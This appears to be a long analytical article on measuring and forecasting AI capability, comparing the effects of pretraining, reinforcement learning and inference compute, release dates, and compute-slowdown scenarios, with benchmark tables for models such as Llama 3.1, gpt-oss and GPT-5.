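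Applying the same methods to GPT-4.5 would have taken longer and required more compute for experiments, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. Redwood Research thinks GPT-4.5 probably didn't receive very effective reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning is inconvenient with such a large model. The factor of 28 therefore compares a large model that got most of its ability from pretraining with a smaller one that had much better post-training. It doesn't show how well a model of GPT-4.5's size would have performed with GPT-5's post-training.

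The factor of 28 also includes extra thinking time. GPT-5's index score is for its high reasoning setting, while GPT-4.5 answers without extended reasoning. If thinking contributed a factor of 3, as it seems to have for Claude 3.7, the remaining factor would be about 9. The index has no score for GPT-5 without thinking, so its gain from thinking may have been larger or smaller than that.

More pretraining was still helping. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* extends the trend from eight Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to GPT-4.5. If GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, its performance was on or slightly above the trend. The capability index gives a similar result, with GPT-4.5 scoring 0.49 units higher than GPT-4, slightly more than a tenfold increase in compute should add.

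However, pretraining had become an expensive way to improve models. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue the hundredfold growth in compute between earlier GPT generations. The article also quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, who believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. GPT-4.5 could be on trend for average capability and still disappoint OpenAI at coding, a skill customers pay for.

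### Ord's exchange rate

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, estimates that it takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to get the same gain as from 100 times as much inference, or thinking time. By this estimate, ten times as much reinforcement learning is worth about three times as much inference.

He read this off two charts of AIME scores that OpenAI published with o1, one plotted against reinforcement learning compute and the other against inference compute. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but each axis is logarithmic and covers about two orders of magnitude. Over that range, more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. The reinforcement learning line is half as steep, so reinforcement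 learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude of compute for the same gain.

Ord found similar results in later charts. In a chart from o3's launch, a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning raised the score on another version of AIME from about 26% to 88%. He also found that o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, which had ten times as much reinforcement learning. On two benchmarks, o3 in turn needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5. That fits his rule if GPT-5 had another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, but OpenAI hasn't published the figure. o3 may also have started from a better pretrained model than o1, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole difference between them.

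Ord then extends the comparison to pretraining. Earlier estimates suggested that 100 times the pretraining compute is worth about 1,000 times the inference compute. By his rule, matching that gain would take a million times as much reinforcement learning compute. Tripling pretraining compute would then be equivalent to a 27-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

Epoch's article on GPT-5 makes a very different claim, that tripling post-training compute had become at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a gain from reinforcement learning. Ord argues that reinforcement learning mainly lets a model make good use of much longer reasoning, and he counts the benefit of that reasoning as a gain from inference. Epoch's claim covers the overall result, including the gain from extra thinking.

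The exchange rate also can't apply to a model that has had no reinforcement learning. Such a model may not be able to use a hundred times as many tokens effectively, so generating more won't necessarily make up for the missing training.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* agrees with Ord that, when a model can solve a task at all, more inference often improves its results more efficiently than more reinforcement learning. But it says that there is little data on reinforcement learning, and that developers have probably made it much more efficient since o1 and o3. It adds that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly, so even a large inference bill may not last. Reinforcement learning can also let a model do tasks that it couldn't do before with any amount of thinking.

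The chess experiment partly supports this last point. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning sometimes raised the correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also strengthened some of the model's wrong choices. On easy puzzles, it mostly reinforced correct moves that were already likely.

Ord's rule is best read as a description of OpenAI's early reasoning models on a few benchmarks. His calculation for pretraining is much less certain because it combines the rule with an exchange rate taken from other systems and tasks.

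### What controlled experiments show

Khatri and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, used more than 400,000 chip-hours to study how scores improve with reinforcement learning. They found that this curve fits well:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves after an amount C of reinforcement learning compute, and R₀ is the share it solves at the start. A is the ceiling that this share approaches as compute increases. M is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B determines how steep the curve is.

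If B is 2, close to the value they found for their best recipe, a model makes 10% of its possible gain with a third of M, 50% with M and 90% with three times M. Another ninefold increase in compute adds less than 10%. So the gain from multiplying reinforcement learning compute depends on how much the developer has already used. Ord thinks OpenAI's charts show the middle of a larger S-curve.

The formula predicted one long run well. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 chip-hours and correctly forecast the rest of a 100,000-hour run with the 8-billion-parameter model. However, the ceiling applies only to one model and one set of problems, and other choices can move it:

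- Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one test.
- Raising the limit on answer length from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but led to a higher final score.
- A larger mixture-of-experts model beat the 8-billion-parameter model with only a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) also found that larger models learn more from a given amount of reinforcement learning compute. It fitted its formula to models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and extrapolated to one with 72 billion. A larger model takes more compute to pretrain, so some of the apparent efficiency of its reinforcement learning comes from that earlier compute.

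Shen and colleagues measured this connection by varying both stages of training. They pretrained chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters, then ran 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning on four of the model sizes. Reinforcement learning compute ranged from 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP. Before scores levelled off, they followed this formula:

score = starting level + slope × log₁₀(reinforcement learning compute/10^20)

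Models with a lower pretraining loss had a higher starting level, which is the score at 10^20 FLOP of reinforcement learning (rank correlation 0.99). Models trained on more tokens had a steeper slope, which is the gain from ten times as much reinforcement learning (correlation 0.84). Better pretraining therefore raised the score at a fixed amount of reinforcement learning and made additional reinforcement learning more useful. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics.

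The straight line and the S-curve are hard to tell apart over a limited range. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), both fitted the results for a 14-billion-parameter model. Shen and colleagues could reliably estimate a ceiling only for their 20-million-parameter model, because the others hadn't trained long enough to approach one. We can't tell from these experiments how close frontier models are to a ceiling, especially since developers can change the model and the training tasks.

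### Adding all the training FLOP

The simplest way to include reinforcement learning in training compute is to add its FLOP to the pretraining FLOP. The total is a physical quantity and gives a fair idea of how much computation the final run needed. But the same kind of change can then look like better methods at one time and more compute at another. The table shows this for a model with 10^26 FLOP of pretraining.

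| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP | |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1.10 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.09× |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.8× |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP | 5.5× |

Suppose each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raises the score by the same amount. The first increase adds only 9% to total compute, so most of the improvement looks like an efficiency gain. The last multiplies the total by 5.5, so the same improvement seems to come mainly from more compute. This change could come quickly. Epoch cites an estimate that developers can increase post-training compute tenfold every four months, which would take it from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months.

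A better reference method would split each compute budget optimally between pretraining and reinforcement learning, much as Hoffmann's formula splits it between model size and data. Shen and colleagues did this for chess by using their fitted formulas to compare 400 splits at each budget. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter one. These budgets were at most 10^21 FLOP, and the task was chess, so the best shares for frontier language models could be quite different.

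Comparisons of compute also depend on the unit. Shen and colleagues count FLOP, while Khatri and colleagues count chip-hours. Khatri's team reached the same ceiling sooner by reducing the time chips spent idle, which saves chip-hours even if the number of operations doesn't change. Redwood Research guesses that o3's reinforcement learning took about as much chip time as GPT-4's pretraining. Because chips run less efficiently during reinforcement learning, equal chip time would mean fewer FLOP than in pretraining.

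### Keeping the quantities separate

Another option is to report pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference compute separately. This fits the experimental results better, since the value of reinforcement learning depends on the pretraining before it. It would also show why GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are hard to place on one scale. GPT-4.5 probably had more pretraining, while GPT-5 had more effective post-training and more thinking time.

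The drawback of using three numbers is that researchers can't rank models by effective compute without a formula for combining them. Outsiders also rarely know how much reinforcement learning a model received. The three numbers would also leave out the work of building training tasks. Redwood Research points out that a company can keep accumulating tasks by paying people to create them, so this work is more like a stock of capital than a multiplier on training compute.

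### Fixing the inference budget

Researchers can also compare models with the same amount of inference compute, so that a model doesn't appear better trained just because it thought for longer. They could set the limit in tokens, FLOP or money, and the choice affects the result. A model with 500 billion active parameters uses about 10^15 FLOP to write 1,000 tokens. A model with 50 billion can write 10,000 tokens with the same compute, so a limit in tokens favours the larger model more than a limit in FLOP does.

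The measured benefit of reinforcement learning can also depend on how many attempts a model gets. In the chess experiments, reinforcement learning clearly improved the models' chances of solving a puzzle in one attempt. When the larger models had 16 attempts, it made little difference, and more pretraining was often a better use of compute.

A low limit can also hide what a reasoning model can do, while a model like GPT-4.5 can't use a high limit because it has no extended thinking mode. Testing each model at several limits and reporting all the scores is more informative. Outsiders can do this for many commercial models, because they can often choose the reasoning setting and count the tokens even when the developer keeps training compute secret. Testing GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting would show how much of its 0.56-unit lead over GPT-4.5 remains when it does little extra thinking.

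## Comparing models by compute and by release date

If later models are better, the cause is more training compute, better methods and data, or longer reasoning at inference, not the release date itself. Release date can be a proxy for compute and efficiency only while both grow steadily.

Testing two models on the same tasks is a better way to compare them than using their compute or release dates. Those are useful when one of the models isn't out yet, or when the two haven't been given the same tests. Researchers at Epoch AI have often recommended compute for this purpose. In the 2024 AXRP podcast interview *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, Epoch's Jaime Sevilla named the yearly growth in training compute as one of the two main numbers to memorise for a quantitative sense of AI.

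### What each guide leaves out

In Ho and colleagues' central estimates, ten times the training compute raises a model's score on the capability index by 0.39 units, and a year of better methods and data raises it by 0.30. With growth in compute included, the frontier rises by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67).

Judging models by release date assumes that each had the usual amount of compute for its time, so it is least accurate when models differ greatly in compute. A model with only a fiftieth of the usual compute would be overrated by 0.168 × ln(50) ≈ 0.66 units, which is more than a year of progress. Judging by raw compute assumes that all models are equally efficient, so it is least accurate when models are released years apart. With a gap of three years, it would overrate the older model by about 0.9 units.

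Release date can also predict capability when growth isn't steady, if changes in compute growth and efficiency growth happen to offset each other. For example, if compute growth slowed from 4.5-fold to 1.5-fold a year, the frontier would stay on trend as long as efficiency growth rose from 6-fold to 18-fold a year. Something similar may have happened after GPT-4, when compute grew slowly in most leading models but capability kept rising. There is no reason to expect such changes to offset each other in general.

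### Same day, different compute

Meta released three sizes of Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024. The benchmark scores come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024), and the index scores come from Epoch AI. The compute figures for the two smaller models were calculated with the 6ND rule, using a training set of about 15 trillion tokens.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B |
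|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| MMLU | 69.4% | 83.6% | 87.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 48.3% | 66.4% | 73.3% |
| GPQA | 32.8% | 46.7% | 51.1% |
| MATH | 51.9% | 68.0% | 73.8% |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 115.4 | 125.5 | 129.0 |

The largest model used about 53 times as much compute as the smallest and did better on every test. The release date does not reflect these differences. The 13.6-point gap on the index equals about a year of progress at the frontier.

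Most of the gain came from the first step up in size. Going from 8B to 70B took about nine times the compute and added 10 index points, while going from 70B to 405B took six times the compute and added 3.5. On MMLU-Pro, after a correction for guessing, each tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by about 0.87 over the first step and 0.44 over the second. These values are close to the slopes that Mertens and colleagues found for all models (0.79) and for large models from major developers (0.47), which gives their regression some support.

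The Llama 3.1 comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Meta used the 405B model to improve the smaller ones during post-training, which probably narrowed the gap. Meta also trained the smaller models for much longer than is compute-optimal, to make them good for their size. Training a larger model for less time could have produced a higher score with the same compute, so this choice widened the gap.

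### Same compute, different years

GPT-3 came out in 2020, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists its training compute as 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives 2.1 million H100-hours for the larger model and a little over a tenth as many for the smaller one. At 40% utilisation, 210,000 H100-hours come to 3.0 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly the same as GPT-3's total. Utilisation of 30–50% gives a range of 2.2–3.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

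In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), the paper that introduced MMLU, GPT-3 scored 43.9%. According to OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b scores 80.4% at its low reasoning setting, 84.0% at medium and 85.3% at high. We would have expected the two models to score about the same based on their raw training compute.

Extra thinking explains little of the gap, because going from the low setting to the high one adds only five points, though the low setting may include some reasoning. Post-training is a bigger difference between the models. GPT-3 was only pretrained and was given a few example questions in its prompt, while gpt-oss-20b also had reinforcement learning similar to o3's. The chip-hours OpenAI gives may leave out this reinforcement learning, because they appear in its description of pretraining.

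The newer model's score is also in dispute. *Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025), an independent evaluation, found only 69% for gpt-oss-20b. It found 66% for the larger gpt-oss-120b, for which OpenAI reports 85.9–90.0%. These results may reflect how the evaluators ran the test, since the larger model scored lower than the smaller one and both scored far below OpenAI's figures. Even 69% is 25 points above GPT-3, so release date predicts the higher score whichever figure is right.

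Over shorter periods, the release date can be much less informative. Llama 2 70B, from July 2023, and Llama 3.1 8B, from July 2024, used roughly the same amount of training compute. They score 113.6 and 115.4 on the index, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Meta's methods had improved over that year, but Meta used the improvement to get similar performance from a model with about a ninth of the parameters, which is much cheaper to run. Another year later, gpt-oss-20b scored 136.8, about 21 points higher than Llama 3.1 8B, with less than half the training compute.

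### When the two guides disagree

Release date couldn't help predict the better model in the Llama 3.1 comparison, nor could compute in the GPT-3 comparison. The better model is harder to predict when the older one was trained with more compute. By the definition of effective compute, the older model should still be ahead if its compute advantage is larger than the efficiency gained since its release.

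GPT-4 came out 16 months before Llama 3.1 8B and, by Epoch's estimate, used about 29 times as much compute. If efficiency grows 6-fold a year, Llama's newer methods and data should offset only about an 11-fold difference in compute, so GPT-4 should still be ahead. It is, with 126.2 points to 115.4. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is very uncertain, but release date alone would have wrongly favored Llama.

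The rule fails badly for Llama 3.1 405B and gpt-oss-20b. The Llama model used about 127 times as much compute and came out only a year earlier, so it should be ahead by around 12 index points. It scored 129.0, about 8 points below gpt-oss-20b's 136.8. The 90% intervals overlap, so gpt-oss-20b's lead isn't certain, but a 12-point lead for Llama is hard to reconcile with the data.

Efficiency alone would explain the result only if training had become about 800 times as efficient in a year. Much of the difference more likely comes from reinforcement learning and thinking time, which the compute figures don't capture, and perhaps from training on text generated by larger models. The Llama model still scores slightly higher on MMLU, which mostly tests knowledge (87.3% to 85.3%). Raw compute and release dates are both poor guides to how two models compare when only one of them reasons at length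 before answering.

### How much variation each one explains

It is easy to pick pairs of models that make either compute or release date look like the better guide, so a large sample is a useful check. In a regression by Mertens and colleagues, training compute explains 32% of the variation in MMLU-Pro scores across all 809 models and 45% among major developers. The release period explains only 3–10%, depending on the sample.

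Compute's apparent advantage over release date depends on which models are in the sample. These models came out within about two and a half years of each other, so release date varied too little to explain much of the difference between them, while the model at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as the one at the 5th.

As a simplification, suppose that ten times the compute always adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a correct answer and a year of shared progress adds 0.43, as in the main regression. Suppose also that models are spread evenly over the ranges of compute and release date, and that the two are unrelated. Each factor's contribution to the variation is then proportional to the square of the product of its effect and its range.

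| Sample | Range of compute | Time span | Compute's share of the explained variation | Date's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the 809 models | 1,321× | 2.5 years | 84% | 16% |
| Models with similar compute | 10× | 2.5 years | 35% | 65% |
| A longer history | 1,321× | 10 years | 25% | 75% |

Compute and time have the same effects in every row. Only the choice of models changes, and that alone reverses which factor looks more important. Mertens and colleagues saw a mild version of this in their own data when they split the major developers' models into a smaller and a larger half. The split narrowed the range of compute, and the share attributed to the release period went up.

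The dating of models also biases the comparison against release period. Most of the sample comes from Hugging Face, where a model's date is the day it was uploaded. A 2023 model that a hobbyist adapted and uploaded in 2025 counts as a 2025 model, even though nearly all of its training took place two years earlier. The sample also leaves out reasoning models, which account for much of the progress in later releases.

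Between 32% and 47% of the variation is specific to individual models, and another 14–34% comes from differences between developers. A prediction for a single model can therefore be far off even if it uses both compute and release date.

### The case for dates

The best argument for comparing models by release date is that release dates are public, while developers of leading models no longer publish their training compute. When Epoch AI launched its capability index, it said it had much less compute data for closed models, especially recent ones. However well compute works as a guide in principle, it is of little use for a model like GPT-6 Astra if nobody outside the company knows how much was used.

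The best models' scores have also tracked release dates closely. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its index has risen nearly linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year. Another Epoch AI analysis, with data going back to December 2021, finds a rate of about 15 points a year since April 2024.

A line through the scores of o1-mini (136.6 in September 2024) and GPT-5 (150 in August 2025) rises by 14.8 points a year. Extended to September 2026, it would have predicted 166, the score that Epoch AI reported for GPT-6 Astra. Some of that accuracy is luck, because a line through o1 (142.7 in December 2024) and GPT-5 would have predicted 162. That is four points too low, which is only about three months of progress.

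The same method would have failed badly a year earlier. Before April 2024, the frontier was rising by about 8 points a year. GPT-4 Turbo scored 127.6 that month, so an analyst who extended the old trend would have expected a score of about 138 by the time GPT-5 came out. GPT-5 scored 150, which would have put the forecast about ten months behind. Epoch notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. An analyst could not have predicted it from release dates alone, and this is the main weakness of a method that leaves out causes.

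The frontier trend also covers only models that set records. Among models without reasoning, the top score rose by only about 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Ordinary releases can be much further behind the frontier. INTELLECT-1, an open model from November 2024, scores 100.2, while o1, released less than three weeks later, scores 142.7.

Index scores should be reported with the date of their edition. Scores moved by a point or so between earlier editions, and in November 2026 Epoch AI changed the method to a Bayesian model. Comparisons are safest when all the scores come from the same edition.

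### How dates and names mislead

The time between training a model and releasing it varies. The training data for Llama 3.1 ended in late 2023, about seven months before its release. For gpt-oss-20b, the gap was 14 months. The end of the data doesn't show when training finished, and OpenAI may have used much newer methods in post-training, but the gap shows that a release date is only a rough guide to when a model was developed. If a company held back a finished frontier model for six months, the unchanged model would appear about 7 points below the trend on the chart.

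Even the release date can be ambiguous. xAI introduced Grok 3 in February 2025, but Epoch's table dates its release to 9 April. At 14 points a year, a two-month difference amounts to more than 2 points, which is as much as the gap between many competing models.

That ambiguity matters because leading models are often close together. In the 2025 data of Ho and colleagues, the top ten were within about 0.2 units of one another, or roughly four months of progress. Release order provides little information about models that close, and it can produce absurd rates of progress, as with Grok 4 and GPT-5.

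Version names are a worse guide than release dates. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and GPT-5.5 Instant 12 days later. GPT-5.5 scores 158.7 on the index and GPT-5.5 Instant scores 143.6, a gap equal to about a year of frontier progress. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 has a higher version number than Claude Opus 4.8 and came out a month later, but it scores slightly lower (155.9 versus 157.7). A model can also improve without a new name. The December 2024 version of DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.1, and the March 2025 version scored 137.1.

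### Choosing a guide

The choice depends on what the models have in common:

1. **For models released together, use training compute.** It works best within one family, where the methods and data are similar. If the developer doesn't publish compute, the number of active parameters is a rough substitute, provided the models trained on similar amounts of text. The guide is failing if a smaller model matches a larger one. Microsoft's Phi-3 models are an example: the version with 7.4 billion parameters scores 121.6 and the one with 14 billion scores 121.0. When this happens, check for differences in data, distillation or thinking time.

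2. **For small models over time, use the release date, but hold training compute roughly constant.** Catch-up progress as fast as Scher estimated quickly makes old compute figures misleading. The guide is failing if newer models of the same size are training on much more text. Llama 3 8B scores 18 points higher than Llama 2 7B, which came out nine months earlier, but it used almost ten times as much compute. Within the Llama 2 family, a tenfold increase over the same range was worth 15 points, so most of the apparent progress over time could have come from compute.

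3. **For successive frontier models, use the release date and the index trend.** Treat models less than about four months apart as too close to call, and use compute as a check if there is an estimate that doesn't come from benchmark scores. The guide is failing if several record-setting models in a row land on the same side of the trend line, as they did after April 2024. In that case, fit a new line to the recent models and find out whether developers have changed how fast they add compute, how they do post-training or how long they let models think.

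## Forecasting capability from compute

A forecast from compute projects each cause of progress separately, so unlike a trend line through release dates, it can account for a likely change in one of them.

### The projection formula

The forecast takes four steps:

1. Project the factor by which training compute will grow each year.
2. Project the factor by which training efficiency will grow each year.
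3. Take the natural logarithm of each factor and add the two.
4. Multiply the sum by k, the capability gained when effective compute grows by a factor of e.

In one line:

yearly gain = k × [ln(compute growth) + ln(efficiency growth)]

With k = 0.168, compute growing 4.5 times a year and efficiency growing 6 times a year, the gain is 0.168 × (1.50 + 1.79) ≈ 0.55 units a year. This matches the frontier's rise on Ho and colleagues' index largely because they calculated the factor of 6 by subtracting compute's contribution from that rise. The formula therefore gives an independent prediction only when a growth rate changes.

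If compute growth falls to 2 times a year, the formula gives 0.42 units, while extrapolation by date still gives 0.55. After one year, the gap would equal about three months of progress, which would be hard to detect because leading models often differ by less than that. After five years, the gap would be about 15 months.

This assumes that efficiency keeps growing 6-fold, but any gains that depend on larger runs or experiments would slow along with compute growth. The table shows how much difference that makes.

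| Scenario | Compute growth | Efficiency growth | Yearly gain | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past rates continue | 4.5× | 6× | 0.55 | 2.8 |
| Compute slows, efficiency doesn't | 2× | 6× | 0.42 | 2.1 |
| Half of efficiency growth slows with compute | 2× | 3.7× | 0.34 | 1.7 |
| All efficiency growth slows with compute | 2× | 2.3× | 0.26 | 1.3 |
| Compute stops growing, efficiency doesn't slow | 1× | 6× | 0.30 | 1.5 |

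The shares are on a logarithmic scale. If all efficiency growth depends on compute growth, slowing compute growth to a doubling each year would slow progress more than stopping compute growth would if efficiency grew independently.

The choice of k matters less here than in most effective-compute calculations. If a forecaster re-estimates efficiency to fit the past trend for each k, the second row gives 0.45 units with the Llama 3.1 slope and 0.39 with the Llama 2 slope. How far efficiency depends on compute is a larger source of uncertainty.

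### What could slow compute growth

Training compute would grow more slowly if growth slowed in any of its three components: the number of chips (which grows by a factor of 1.69 a year in Epoch AI's breakdown), the length of training runs (1.53) or the speed of each chip (1.41).

Run length is the easiest of these to put a limit on. Suppose a developer wants a model by a fixed date and can't change the chips or the method once training starts. A longer run has to start earlier, with worse chips and methods. If L is the length of the run in years and g is the logarithmic yearly rate at which chips and methods improve, the run's effective compute is proportional to

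L × e^(−gL)

For a training run that must end by a fixed date, effective compute is largest when the run's length L is 1/g years, where g is the combined continuous growth rate of chip speed and algorithmic efficiency. If chips get 1.41 times as fast and methods 6 times as efficient each year, g is about 2.1 and the best length is between five and six months. If efficiency grows only 3 times a year, the best length is about eight months. Epoch thinks GPT-4.5's run lasted 90 to 165 days, so runs may not be able to get much longer before it is better to wait and start later. Developers can upgrade during a run, which relaxes the limit somewhat. If run length stopped growing and the other two trends behind compute growth continued, training compute would grow 2.4 times a year.

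Chip supply points to a similar rate, since the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year. For the largest training run to grow 4.5 times a year, its share of the world's AI chips would have to rise 1.8 times a year. Companies have some slack, since OpenAI spent only 9.6% of its 2024 R&D compute budget on final runs. Raising that to half would make the final run about five times larger, roughly one year of growth at the old rate, but would leave less compute for experiments.

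Money also limits compute growth. If Anthropic's compute spending kept growing fourfold a year, its yearly bill would rise from about $40 billion to $640 billion in two years. OpenAI's 2025 projections, used in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), imply that its compute will keep growing at close to the past rate until about 2028 and then grow more slowly.

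If power use per chip stayed the same and the number of chips grew 1.69 times a year, the largest run would need nearly 14 times as much power after five years. Developers have to arrange sites, power and chips well in advance. Whitfill and colleagues cite an Epoch AI article in which Edelman and Ho (2025) argue that increasing lead times will slow the growth of compute.

Developers or governments could also choose to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. Past growth in compute doesn't indicate when developers might hold a model back.

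A new cluster takes time to affect the frontier. The developer has to install the chips, train a model for several months, and then post-train and test it. If that takes nine months, a forecast that counts the compute from the day the cluster opens will be about 0.4 units too high at the past rate of progress. The lag also gives forecasters some warning, because they will see a slowdown in construction before it affects released models.

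### Time horizons under a compute slowdown

Whitfill and colleagues worked out what a slowdown would do to time horizons, the length of the tasks that models can complete. They start with two assumptions. One is that the time horizon depends only on effective compute. The other describes how methods improve:

rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the efficiency multiplier and E is the compute used for experiments. A larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly as methods improve, and a larger λ means that extra experiments help more. Dividing both sides by A shows that efficiency grows at a rate proportional to E^λ/A^β. If experimental compute grows steadily, this rate settles down only when A^β grows as fast as E^λ. In the long run, therefore:

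growth rate of efficiency = (λ/β) × growth rate of experimental compute

They also assume that training and experimental compute stay in a fixed proportion. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons and compute each grew at a roughly constant rate, which in this model implies that the two growth rates are proportional. Halving the growth rate of compute would then halve the growth rate of time horizons. These rates are logarithmic, so half of 4.5-fold growth is about 2.1-fold growth, which is close to the scenario in the table where all efficiency growth slows with compute.

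To check part of the model, they compared time horizons within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. On logarithmic scales, time horizon should rise in a straight line as training compute increases, with the same slope in both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups they compared, and 95% after they adjusted for models trained on more or less text than optimal. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. They don't consider this evidence decisive. They estimated most of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and the line flattened somewhat at the top.

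The forecast uses OpenAI's projected compute spending to 2030 and assumes that spending will keep growing at the 2029–2030 rate after that. It also assumes that the compute a dollar buys will keep increasing at its past rate.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the past trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | about 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | about 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
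| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% success, if returns to compute diminish | 7 years |

Harder milestones have longer delays because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute growth slows. The last row uses a curve that flattens as compute grows, which fitted the model families slightly better. That change adds five years to the delay for one-week tasks.

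Whitfill and colleagues also tried adding human researchers to the model. If staff numbers kept growing while compute growth halved, growth in time horizons would fall by about 45% instead of 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time-horizon measure, predicts a milder slowdown. It suggests that developers would partly make up for limited compute by investing more in better methods, and that progress would speed up once AI could do much of the research.

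Whitfill and colleagues exclude that last possibility by assuming that compute is the bottleneck in research, so AI systems that do more of the work can't speed it up. Evidence from 2026 makes that assumption doubtful. METR, which developed the time-horizon measure, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to research.

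Under the projection formula, doubling the yearly gain from 0.55 to 1.1 units requires effective compute to grow about 730-fold (27²) a year instead of 27-fold. If raw compute still grew 4.5-fold, efficiency would have to grow about 160-fold. Some of that apparent efficiency growth could be reinforcement learning or thinking time that the compute figures leave out, or k could be higher for current models, in which case less growth would be needed. The delays in the table are therefore best read as what would happen if AI did little to speed up its own development.

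### Aschenbrenner's count

The best-known forecast of this kind is in Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, from June 2024. Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, counted the orders of magnitude of effective compute that developers would add after GPT-4. He expected raw compute and training efficiency to contribute about half an order of magnitude each per year, or one in total, with further gains from what he called "unhobbling", which covers post-training and other ways of getting more capability from a model.

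His projection for raw compute held up reasonably well for the largest runs. Growth of half an order of magnitude a year from GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP would reach about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP by February 2025. Epoch estimates that Grok 3, released that month, used more than twice as much, and the plausible range for GPT-4.5 is 1–6 × 10^26 FLOP.

Converting the capability index into orders of magnitude of effective compute gives the total. The figures for GPT-6 Astra are rougher because they use Epoch's published scores, converted at about 25 points per unit.

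| Period | Aschenbrenner's rate | Index converted at k = 0.168 | Range across the Llama slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 (2.4 years) | 2.4 | 2.7 | 2.3–3.8 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra (3.5 years) | 3.5 | 4.1 | 3.5–5.8 |

Progress has been at least as fast as his count of compute and efficiency implied. The converted figures should be somewhat higher than his count because they include post-training and thinking time, which he counted separately. This is a fairly weak test, since the choice of k changes the result by more than the gap between forecast and outcome. The comparison also doesn't show that he divided the total correctly. Compute grew slowly in most leading models after GPT-4, so efficiency and post-training probably contributed more than he expected.

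His revenue forecast was too high. He expected a single company's AI revenue to reach an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026, but the leading AI companies were still well short of that. The shortfall matters for compute because revenue helps pay for larger training runs.

Aschenbrenner also considered it strikingly plausible that models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. That year hasn't come yet, but METR's findings at Anthropic make the forecast look less far-fetched than it did to many readers in 2024. However, the forecast requires an additional judgment about how much effective compute separates a current model from one that can do the job.

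### What ten times the effective compute buys

In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt tries to express effective compute in terms of human ability. He considers AI systems that are already about as good as top human professionals, and asks what better algorithms would add. He guesses that each tenfold increase in effective compute could buy all of the following at once:

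- three times as many copies of the AI
- 1.25 times the speed
- an improvement of about 1.2 standard deviations in ability within a profession

In a profession with 2 million people whose abilities follow a normal distribution, the median person ranks 1 millionth. Someone one standard deviation above the median ranks about 300,000th, someone two above ranks about 50,000th, and someone three above ranks about 2,700th. Greenblatt also considers a simpler rule in which each tenfold increase improves an AI's rank 20-fold, for example from 1,000th to 50th. He thinks this rule may work better around the level of top humans but predicts progress that is too slow beyond that level.

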